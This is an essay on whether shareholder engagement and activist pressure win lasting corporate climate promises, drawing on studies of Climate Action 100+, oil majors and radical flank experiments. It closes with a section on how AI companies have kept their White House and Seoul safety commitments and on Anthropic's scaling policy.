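Suppose listed steelmakers emitted 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel before the coalition existed and 1.8 afterwards, a fall of 0.2. If unlisted steelmakers' emissions fell by 0.15, from 2.1 to 1.95, the coalition's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 0.05 tonnes per tonne of steel. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the coalition. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends before the coalition started, which makes the assumption more believable.

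The method still goes wrong if investors picked companies that were about to improve, but the coalition's first 100 targets were the companies with the highest emissions in a 2015 database. Emissions estimates were so rough that only 46 of them are in a rival database's top 100, and 23 are not in its top 300. Which large polluters made the list was therefore partly luck, almost as in an experiment, and economists call this kind of study a quasi-experiment. But in June 2018 the coalition added 61 more companies, including Walmart and BMW, without publishing a criterion. Investors told Hastreiter that they had picked these for their strategic importance and to balance the regions, using what they already knew about them.

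### Better targets, the same emissions

Hastreiter measured all three things the coalition had asked for. For reporting, the study used a language model to measure how many sentences in the annual reports of 425 companies were about climate, including the board's role. For emissions and targets, it covered 226 companies in nine industries and measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. Scope 1 emissions are a company's own, Scope 2 emissions come from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 emissions come from its suppliers and customers. The study included Scope 3 emissions wherever they were important. They make up most of an oil company's total, because its customers burn the fuel.

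Five years after the launch, the coalition had made no detectable difference to reporting or emissions. The estimated effect on emissions intensity was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.1, so the study rules out a large effect but not a small one.

Companies' targets did change. The table shows how much companies changed the emissions intensity they planned for each year, relative to unlisted companies. The figures are in standard deviations and are adjusted for how strict each country's climate policy was. A negative number means more ambitious targets, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 1% level.

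| Target year | First 100 companies | 61 companies added later |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| 2035 | −0.13 | −0.61* |
| 2050 | −0.42 | −1.18* |

The first 100 companies are the cleaner test, and the coalition achieved little or nothing with them. The result for 2050 is only weakly significant, and it is not significant in a second analysis that follows the effect year by year. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 61 companies that the investors themselves chose, and even these did not clearly tighten their targets for 2025.

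Investors may have known which companies were about to set targets anyway, or they may have been good at judging which could be persuaded, a skill some of them described to Hastreiter as part of the "art of engagement". The added companies were also smaller, with about half the emissions of the first group and a little over half the market value, so they may have been easier to influence. The study can't separate these explanations. This is the selection problem again, but because the study includes both groups, it shows how much better the hand-picked companies look.

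The coalition's size didn't seem to matter much either, since companies on the list did not reliably improve more when members owned a larger combined stake. Members also didn't appear to get larger improvements from companies they owned that weren't on the list.

These results have limits. The coalition did not explicitly ask for actual emissions cuts until 2023, after the emissions data end. The method also subtracts anything that affected listed and unlisted companies equally, so if the coalition helped make climate targets normal across whole industries, that effect would not appear in the results. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, Hastreiter stressed that the research does not show that collective engagement is ineffective. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, which would, if anything, be a reason to hope for a better result.

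### Why other studies found more

Kevin Chuah, a researcher at the Wharton School, and two colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Hastreiter, they found that listed companies reduced their emissions intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. They also found signs that the improvement spread to unlisted companies that shared a director with a listed one. *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, an Investor Group on Climate Change podcast episode featuring the research, describes the design as causal and says engagement can reduce all three scopes of emissions. Hastreiter disputes that the study establishes causation and says it leaves out Scope 3, so Hastreiter and the podcast may be describing different versions of the study.

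Chuah's team also measured intensity differently, dividing emissions by a financial figure instead of physical output. If a refinery's emissions and output stay the same and the price of its fuel rises by 25%, its emissions per dollar of sales fall by 20% without any real improvement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hastreiter repeated the analysis with emissions per dollar of revenue and still found no significant effect. The estimate pointed towards lower emissions but was too imprecise to mean much.

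The choice of comparison companies may matter more. Hastreiter compared listed companies with other large polluters in the same industries, and argues that the companies in Chuah's comparison may find it harder or easier to cut emissions than one another. A cement maker releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, while a software company can cut much of its footprint by buying clean electricity. It is hard to say which study is closer to the truth, but Hastreiter's is more convincing on emissions because it uses a physical measure and compares companies that are more alike.

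Another group looked at what companies wrote. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and sort them into specific and vague ones. Their "cheap talk index" is

cheap talk = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

A company with ten climate commitments, six of them vague, would score 0.6. Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 reports from about 1,500 large companies between 2010 and 2020. Companies on the coalition's list scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower than others in the same industry and year. Setting an externally verified climate target made no clear difference to the score, and companies that publicly supported a well-known standard for climate reporting tended to make vaguer commitments.

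This fits the idea that direct questions from investors produce more precise answers than general statements of support do. But the calculation does not compare each company with its own past, so the listed companies may already have been more precise than others before the coalition existed. It also measures something different from Hastreiter's study of annual reports, since a company can replace a vague sentence about climate with a specific one without writing more on the subject.

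In *Climate Risk Engagements*, Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2025) studied private talks that one of the world's largest investors, acting alone, held with companies. After the talks, companies were more likely to commit to a science-based target and to report on climate. Their emissions also fell, but only in Scopes 1 and 2 and by too little for net zero. Talks about social issues were not followed by the same changes, which suggests that the climate talks themselves had some effect, although the investor chose which companies to talk to. Companies may take negotiations with a single large shareholder more seriously than negotiations with several hundred investors who have different priorities.

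The studies agree more about companies' climate promises than about their emissions. Both Hastreiter and Derrien's team found better targets, at least at companies that investors had picked, and Bingler's team found more precise ones.

### Promises made to avoid a vote

Private talks often take place after investors have filed a shareholder proposal. *From Commitment to Implementation*, by Berridge and Gerson, reports that since 2009, investors have withdrawn more than a third of nearly 2,700 climate proposals at American companies in return for a commitment. Berridge and Gerson both work for Ceres, an American investor network that helps run Climate Action 100+.

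In 2021 Ceres tracked 151 climate proposals, 70 of which investors withdrew in exchange for a commitment from the company. Three years later, it followed up on the 66 commitments it had enough information to assess. Companies had fully or mostly carried out 73% of them, partly carried out 23%, and failed completely on only two. Bank of America, for example, had promised to stop financing fossil fuel projects in the Arctic, but replaced the restriction with "enhanced due diligence".

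This is a much better record than that of the egg pledges due in 2025, but the promises were different. Some were to publish a report or set a target, which a company can do without cutting its emissions. Ceres also relied on the investors who had negotiated the deals to assess how well companies had carried them out, and those investors had some reason to be generous. The study had no comparison group, so some of the companies might have done the same without a proposal.

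A few of the promises did involve real reductions. New York State's pension fund filed a proposal at the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs in late 2020, and the company agreed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 25% by 2025, a goal it met early. After a second proposal in 2023, it added a goal of "near net-zero" emissions by 2050.

Ceres also checked what happened after 18 climate proposals won a majority in 2021, a record at the time. Although none was legally binding, companies fully or mostly carried out 11 of them and partly carried out another six. Of the seven that were carried out only partly or not at all, five asked for cuts in Scope 3 emissions at companies where these are high, including oil and gas producers. Managers were apparently less willing to follow an advisory vote when it affected what their companies sold.

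Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2019) also found that shareholder activism led companies to disclose more about their climate risks, especially when the request came from large, long-term investors. *Carrots and Sticks in Private Climate Governance* (Gilligan 2018) had argued that climate activism by shareholders mostly failed because it was too confrontational. The activism did at least obtain disclosure, although disclosure costs a company much less than building a different kind of power station.

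More shareholder proposals did not lead to lower emissions. American companies may leave a proposal off the ballot if it concerns "ordinary business", and for decades they have asked staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to confirm that they could. In November 2021 the SEC unexpectedly narrowed this exception. A year later, its staff accepted 23% of companies' ordinary-business claims, down from 40%, and rejected 54%, up from 25%.

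Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy*, used this change as another quasi-experiment. Investors filed more climate proposals, and companies with high emissions reported more contact with investors. But these companies did not cut their emissions, promise larger cuts or spend more on new equipment. Their shares fell by 1.6% after the announcement, a loss of about $26 billion. Matsusaka and colleagues think the shares fell mainly because investors saw the change as a sign of stricter climate policy to come.

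The study counts only direct emissions from large sites in the United States, and it has data on pledges for only about a third of its observations. It also tests the effect of additional proposals, which may have been weaker than those already reaching the ballot. Still, it is evidence that a lack of opportunities to vote was not the main thing holding shareholders back.

### Three seats on Exxon's board

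The biggest victory for confrontation came in May 2021, when three of the four candidates that Engine No. 1 had nominated won seats on ExxonMobil's twelve-member board. Engine No. 1 was a small new investment fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company. Its case was mainly financial. Exxon had spent heavily on projects with poor returns, lost $22 billion in 2020 and had no convincing plan for a world that used less oil. Large public pension funds backed the campaign, and the biggest asset managers supported at least some of its candidates.

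This campaign seemed more likely than others to force a lasting commitment, because the new directors could vote on the company's strategy. In January 2022 Exxon announced that it aimed for net zero emissions by 2050, but the goal covered only emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, not from the fuel its customers burn.

Exxon also planned to spend more on technologies such as carbon capture and hydrogen, but kept expanding its oil and gas business. In 2024 it completed the purchase of Pioneer, a large Texan oil producer, for about $60 billion. As of that December, it planned to produce 5.4 million barrels of oil and gas a day by 2030, compared with about 3.7 million in 2021. A year later it cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

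We don't know what Exxon would have done without the three new directors, and the other nine could outvote them. Oil prices also rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made drilling more profitable. But the way Engine No. 1 won may have limited what it could achieve. Many shareholders had backed it to get better returns, and once oil provided those, they had little reason to demand a change of direction.

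### Follow This and the retreat of Shell and BP

Follow This, a Dutch group founded in 2015, buys shares in oil companies so it can put climate resolutions to a vote. The group asks the companies to set targets that cover their customers' emissions as well as their own. At Shell, support grew from less than 3% in 2016 to 30% in 2021. Such a resolution needs 75% to pass under British law, but 30% was enough to embarrass the board.

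In the United States, a Follow This proposal asking Chevron to substantially reduce its customers' emissions won 61% support in 2021, on the same day as the Exxon board vote. That October, Chevron responded with a target to cut its emissions per unit of energy, including customers' emissions, by just over 5% between 2016 and 2028. Chevron can meet this target even if its total emissions rise, so the target does not commit it to the reduction the proposal had asked for. In 2023, a similar proposal at Chevron won only about 10%.

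Shell and BP had gone further, partly through collaboration with investors. In December 2018 Shell announced jointly with members of Climate Action 100+ that it would set short-term carbon targets and link executives' pay to them. In 2019 BP's board supported a resolution from coalition investors that asked the company to explain how its strategy fitted the Paris Agreement, and it passed with 99% of the vote. BP went much further in 2020 and made one of the most expensive promises any large oil company had ever made, to produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030 than in 2019.

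BP reduced the planned cut to 25% in February 2023, when high prices were bringing it record profits. Two years later it abandoned the cut, planned to increase production, and reduced its planned spending on cleaner energy by more than $5 billion a year. By then Elliott, a hedge fund that wanted higher returns, had built a stake of about 5%. Climate-minded shareholders protested in April 2025, when about 24% of votes went against the chairman's re-election, but BP kept its new strategy. Shareholders who want less climate action can use the same methods as those who want more.

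Shell weakened its climate targets in March 2024. It had planned to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 100% by 2050. It loosened the 2030 target to 15–20%, dropped the 2035 target and kept the 2050 target.

This fits the model in which a company keeps its word only while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Oil had become more profitable, and the new directors, the joint statements and the near-unanimous vote did not change that. Investors could have punished the companies, but most didn't. One exception Hastreiter mentions is the Church of England, a founding member of the coalition, which sold its oil and gas shares in 2023 after Shell and BP had retreated. By selling, the church made a public point but gave up its votes at those companies.

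### Exxon takes its shareholders to court

Follow This and Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, filed a proposal for Exxon's 2024 annual meeting. They asked the company to go "beyond current plans" and cut emissions faster, including those of its customers. A similar proposal had won only about 10% of the vote the year before, so Exxon was unlikely to lose the vote.

Exxon sued both investors in a federal court in Texas in January 2024 instead of asking the SEC's staff for permission to leave the proposal out. The investors withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but Exxon continued the case, arguing that they would file it again. The judge dropped Follow This from the case because it was based abroad. Arjuna then promised not to submit such a proposal again, and the judge dismissed the rest of the case in June.

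The court never decided whether the proposal was allowed, but Exxon got what it wanted. Filing a proposal had been one of the cheapest ways to pressure a large company, and now it could lead to a legal bill that a small investor couldn't afford. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, voted against Exxon's whole board in protest, but shareholders re-elected every director. Exxon's 2025 ballot had no shareholder proposals. That year, Follow This announced it would pause its climate resolutions because too few large investors supported them.

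Exxon's willingness to fight such a weak proposal fits Baron and Diermeier's prediction that companies will resist simply to look tough.

### Members leave and the rules change

Climate Action 100+ began with fairly modest requests. Its second phase, which runs until 2030, was meant to shift the focus from disclosure to "the implementation of climate transition plans", according to Ballotpedia's *Climate Action 100+*. In February 2024, JP Morgan's asset management arm, State Street and Pimco left, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international division. State Street said the new phase conflicted with its independence in voting and engagement.

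Political attacks had also made membership risky for asset managers with clients in both parties. Republicans in the House of Representatives accused the coalition of being a "climate cartel" whose members jointly pressured companies, and in late 2024 a committee report claimed that it had colluded to take over Exxon's board. That November, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their shares to reduce coal production. The firms denied it.

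The departures may have reduced the coalition's influence less than the headlines implied. It still had over 600 members in July 2025, and Hastreiter found no sign that its members' huge combined holdings had helped it, and suggests that a smaller coalition whose members agree might even do better. But the political backlash also affected investors who worked alone. *Climate Risk Engagements* found that the large investor it studied held fewer talks about climate after the backlash, especially in industries where climate matters less financially.

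In February 2025, the SEC made both public votes and private talks harder. It withdrew its 2021 guidance, so companies could again exclude more shareholder proposals as ordinary business. It also warned that a large investor that pressed management to change a policy, for example by linking its vote to the demand, might face much stricter reporting rules. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they were still allowed to say.

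In November 2025 the SEC went further and mostly stopped judging disputes over whether companies could leave out shareholder proposals in the coming season, which Matsusaka and colleagues call "a broad elimination of the no-action letter process". A company no longer needed the staff to agree with its reasons for leaving a proposal out. A shareholder who objected could still go to court, but that costs far more than filing a proposal.

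If the extra proposals after 2021 did not reduce emissions, losing them may not do much harm. Losing the private deals probably matters more. An investor can withdraw a proposal in exchange for a promise only if the company expects the proposal to reach the ballot, and most of the commitments that Ceres followed up had begun as such exchanges. The new rules therefore weaken collaboration as well as confrontation, because investors who negotiated politely could often put the matter to a vote if talks failed.

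### Why distant targets are easy to win

A target for 2050 costs a company very little when it sets it. Suppose meeting the target will cost $1 billion and the company discounts future costs by 8% a year. That cost is equivalent to about $926 million today if it is due next year, but only about $99 million if it is due in 30 years. If managers also see only a one-in-four chance that anyone will hold their successors to the promise, the expected cost falls to about $25 million. A weak threat can be enough to win a promise that cheap, and the managers get the praise now. AI developers can make a similar promise by committing to strict precautions for models far more capable than any they expect to build soon.

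This would explain why Hastreiter found improvements in targets for 2035 and 2050 but none for 2025, and why long-term targets spread so quickly. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) covers 1,972 large companies, most of them in high-emission industries. The number with long-term net zero commitments rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 (63%) in 2024.

Dietz and Hastreiter then compared companies before and after they made these commitments, using similar companies without a commitment as controls. Most estimates showed emissions falling slightly in the first years, but they were too imprecise to rule out no change. Some companies improved their long-term planning, often starting shortly before they announced the target. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the commitments are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". The improvement in planning is a reason not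 to dismiss the commitments, but it may show that companies announce a target once they have already decided to change.

Companies can have good reasons to wait, since clean technology may become cheaper and governments may change their policies. But a late cut helps the climate less than an early one, even if the company reaches zero on time, because warming depends on total emissions. In an assessment of about 550 companies, their combined planned emissions intensity was 61% above a path compatible with 1.5°C of warming, though the share of companies on such a path had risen from 9% in 2020 to 30% (Insurance Journal, 2025).

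Companies also seem to face few consequences for missing their emissions targets. Hastreiter cites research by Jiang, Kim and Lu that found no evidence of penalties. The executives who set a 2050 target will have retired by the time anyone can tell whether the company met it.

Shareholders who can win only one concession would probably do better to ask for a modest emissions cut within three to five years than for net zero by 2050. The company will resist the earlier target more, because the managers who agree to it will have to make the cut themselves. But investors can check the result while those managers are still in charge, as New York's pension fund could at Cleveland-Cliffs.

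## Experiments and field studies on mixing confrontation with cooperation

When the Rainforest Action Network called a boycott of the office supplies chain Staples over deforestation in Indonesia, Staples chose to cooperate with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, give this as an example of a radical flank effect that helped the moderates. If this is typical, a movement does not have to choose between confrontation and collaboration, because different groups can do each. But radical groups can also hurt moderate ones.

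Experiments can help show whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones, which is hard to learn from past movements because radical groups don't appear at random. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the sociologist Haines, who named the "radical flank effect" in 1984, argued that white donors gave more to moderate Black civil rights organisations in the 1960s because more radical ones had emerged. But donations might have grown anyway, and activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention.

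### How radicals change opinions of moderates

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked people what they thought of invented activist groups. In the first experiment, 1,116 people each read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

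In the first experiment, one group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale when the radicals damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained, 0.95 points in the first experiment.

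Radical demands, by contrast, did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people judge a group more by what it does than by its mission statement. A group that asks for much more than its allies but behaves just as politely may therefore do little to make them look reasonable, at least to the public.

Participants read about the two groups one right after the other, which probably sharpened the contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the groups weeks apart, and often from opponents who want to blur the difference.

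Later experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested reactions to fake newspaper articles about protests. When 485 people in Britain read about a dispute over sustainable catering at a university, the presence of a violent group increased support for the moderates. When 455 people read about opponents of fracking in the United States, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics like blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists who used them, but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement.

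In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise the messages they share. A moderate group can do both by criticising the radicals' tactics while repeating the shared demand.

### The evidence from Just Stop Oil

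In April 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blockaded oil depots and refineries. In *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, Ozden and Glover compared three surveys of about 2,000 people each, from before, during and after most of the protests. Only 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for climate policies did not fall. The share of people willing to take part in some climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, though this could easily be due to chance.

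That November, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

The protests probably explain only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total increase of 0.06. A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests and may account for much of the rest. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and people who already disliked environmental groups seem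 to have become slightly more hostile to these policies.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) follows the group's campaign until March 2025, when it announced an end to its protests. The study found no lasting turn against climate policy. Newspaper articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of the group. But when the researchers asked 250 people what Just Stop Oil wanted, only 17 could say with reasonable accuracy. The Conservative government also cited the group to justify stricter protest laws, which apply to other activists too. Berglund and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on whether Just Stop Oil helped or hurt moderate groups. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, so they had no obvious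 motive to understate its success.

These studies suggest that disruptive protests usually make the protesters less popular but do little harm to their cause. Moderate groups benefit only slightly, if at all. But a company will make a promise only if it expects something from the moderate group or fears something from another group, so a small rise in the moderates' popularity isn't enough.

### Two kinds of activist facing one company

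Baron and colleagues studied this situation with a formal model and an online experiment. A confrontational activist and a cooperative one faced two companies, one interested only in profit and the other inclined to regulate itself. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the companies offered to work with the cooperative one. In the earlier model's terms, the confrontational activist threatens the harm, while the cooperative one provides the reward and perhaps a cheaper way to comply.

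The donors in the experiment noticed that the cooperative activist was benefiting from the confrontational activist's threat, and moved money to the confrontational one. They moved more when the activists cared about their joint achievements rather than only their own. The confrontational activist threatened the self-regulating company less, and that company offered less in return. A company with a good reputation may therefore be able to get a partner with a smaller offer.

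Records of real partnerships are broadly consistent with this. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe?* describes research by Kate Odziemkowska, a management professor at the University of Toronto, on 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups between 1988 and 2012. They clashed more than 1,800 times and formed 357 partnerships, mostly between companies and moderate groups. Many companies looked for a partner only after activists had targeted them, when willing partners were harder to find. Nike was still able to work with activists to improve its operations after they accused it of using sweatshops in the 1990s, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists*.

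Moderate groups with close ties to radical ones, such as shared board members or past joint campaigns, worked with companies more often than other moderate groups did. Odziemkowska argues that such a group can more easily talk to its radical allies, who might otherwise attack it, about partnering with a company. Companies may also value a partner that can calm its allies.

### When a partner becomes a shield

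*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) found that companies which worked with one environmental group faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from others if that group was well connected within the movement or known for mobilising its grassroots. Criticism from the media and others also fell. The partner may have passed on accurate news that the company was improving, or its good reputation may have protected a company that was doing very little, and a count of protests can't show which.

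This difference can determine whether a company makes a commitment. The company in the earlier made-up example agreed to a $10 million demand because it faced a 0.3 chance of $40 million in damage, an expected loss of $12 million. If taking on a respected partner lowers that chance to 0.2, the expected loss falls to $8 million and the company can refuse. Unless the partner offers a valuable reward or brings the cost of the demand down to $8 million, the movement loses a concession it would have won without the partnership.

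A partner that sees this happening may still be reluctant to leave or press harder, because it depends on the company for money or access. Thorbjørn Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal protection group Anima International, calls such a captured partner a "free bodyguard". One fast food company told campaigners it had chosen to work with "a single external strategic partner" on each part of its sustainability strategy, which gave it a reason not to meet more demanding groups. A company can hold one or two meetings a year with its partner and say it is working hard on a problem without changing anything.

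Groups that work with companies also risk losing their own supporters. After BP's 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Odziemkowska says, donations fell by more than half for groups that had worked with BP or any other oil and gas company. Chicago Booth's *2017–18 Year in Review*, which summarises research on the same spill by Pontikes and McDonnell, mentions a fall only for groups that had worked with BP. The prospect of losing donors should make groups more careful about which companies they work with. But these donors were reacting to a disaster, and they may have punished groups whose partnerships were useful along with groups that companies had captured. A group that loses donors may also depend more on corporate money.

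The main reply to the worry about capture is that partners learn things outsiders can't, because companies usually have to open documents and internal processes to them. Schiønning argues that even talks that end without a deal help campaigners tell a real obstacle from an excuse. Companies become defensive once a campaign starts, so a purely confrontational group loses much of this information. But a partner gains little influence from the information if it has promised to keep quiet or depends too much on the partnership to leave. Schiønning thinks cooperative groups should push companies to meet other campaigners once progress stops.

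### One group in both roles

Schiønning doubts that splitting the roles of "good cop" and "bad cop" between two groups works as well in practice as in theory. The company may meet only the good cop, who can't apply much pressure. If the two groups coordinate closely, the company may stop trusting the good cop, and the groups may still disagree about strategy. Odziemkowska's finding about groups with radical friends suggests that this loss of trust isn't inevitable, although friendly ties are less provocative than a joint campaign.

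Both roles have weaknesses when a pledge comes due. Bad cops often have only a few activists and a small budget, and hundreds of companies have missed cage-free deadlines, apparently because they believed they could avoid or outlast a campaign. Good cops can be so patient that the company never has to act.

Schiønning therefore recommends a "fair cop", a single group that starts in good faith, gives warning before it escalates and campaigns publicly if talks fail. In one case, a large retailer quietly narrowed a cage-free commitment that Anima International had publicly praised, then dodged six written requests to discuss the change. The campaigners then sent it a record of all their past praise, warned that its reputation would suffer if the breach became public, and contacted its global headquarters through another group. After nine months and 42 messages in the main email thread, the retailer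 restored the original commitment.

The praise was useful because the retailer had accepted public credit for a specific promise, and the campaigners knew the subject well enough to notice the change. But the threat of exposure still mattered. The fair cop had delayed confrontation and made it more precise. When this works, it costs less than a public campaign.

In the second case, other groups were already campaigning against a company that had not carried out its cage-free policy, and they advised Anima International to criticise it strongly. Anima International instead held a friendly first meeting with the company, though it mentioned that it might join the campaign. After three meetings the company was willing to talk, and several months later it reached an agreement with the groups that had led the campaign. Schiønning gives most of the credit to those groups' sustained work, so the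 case was partly a division of labour.

Two successes picked by an advocate of the method can't show how often it works. Schiønning also admits that some companies won't meet any group that runs campaigns, and that a group acting as a fair cop will rule out some harsh tactics, such as protests at executives' homes.

### When mixing backfires

The clearest evidence that mixing confrontation with cooperation can either help or hurt campaigners comes from American hydropower. Grandy and Hiatt examined 778 licence applications between 1987 and 2019, some of which faced both protests and formal objections from environmentalists. In states where regulators had wide discretion, this combination made approval take 90% longer, a delay of about four years, but where the law left them little discretion, it made approval 33% faster.

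Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. Regulators who are free to decide have to answer for the decision, so protests threaten their reputation, and an agreement with the moderates can protect it. Regulators with little discretion can blame the law, and the politicians who wrote it can dismiss all the opponents as extremists. The result for states with little discretion is less certain because only 187 applications came from them, and if the national rate of 12% held there, only about 22 of those faced both tactics.

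The study measured government licences, so it applies to corporate promises only by analogy. If the analogy holds, protests should help a negotiator most when the executive they are dealing with has the authority to agree and would be blamed for refusing, and less when that executive can say the decision was made elsewhere.

Violence makes it easier for opponents to treat a whole movement as extreme. When anti-abortion radicals burned down American clinics, politicians used the attacks to discredit moderate groups too. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues included stone-throwing and still found that moderates benefited, but no one tried to persuade participants that the moderates and radicals were the same.

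How well people know the issue probably matters too. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of 120 academic experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Social Change Lab suspects that radical tactics help moderates most in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. In a small or new movement, many people may not know that a moderate group exists, and the radicals may shape their impression of the whole cause.

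## The AI record: what cooperation has obtained

Twenty-two AI companies signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or both between July 2023 and May 2024. They agreed to these in talks with governments, and some had help from outside evaluators or from employees who already wanted stricter rules. If cooperation alone can win lasting promises, some of the evidence should be in these commitments.

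### Scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point on an indicator only if, by the end of 2024, the company itself had published evidence that it had done what it promised. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

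| Share of the 30 indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was about 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is due more to which companies chose to sign first than to the effect of signing.

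Companies did worst at protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% and its results section 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but withhold details that could help thieves. But for each indicator, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have said more.

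The high scores need similar care. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but that average includes full marks for companies that made neither. The other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This fits the prediction that collaboration without a threat wins mainly measures that are easy for companies to take, although they may have taken harder ones without disclosing them.

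### Frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen had one that December. Three of those ten had a framework before the summit, so of the thirteen companies that still had to write one, at most seven did so on time. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu still had none ten months after the deadline.

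Some of these gaps remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Having a framework doesn't guarantee much. The Index's reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that connects crossing a threshold to a release decision. They also couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.

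Companies have also fallen short on routine publishing and testing. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety report late and with little detail, and OpenAI shortened its testing time.

### How Anthropic came to promise a pause

The most ambitious promise of this period came from a friendly relationship between a company and an evaluator. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, had been developing the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", an early form of frontier safety framework. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it.

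The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2023) promised "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting it "unilaterally".

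The promise had weak points from the beginning. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, so nobody could say exactly what would trigger a pause there. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, reports that a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

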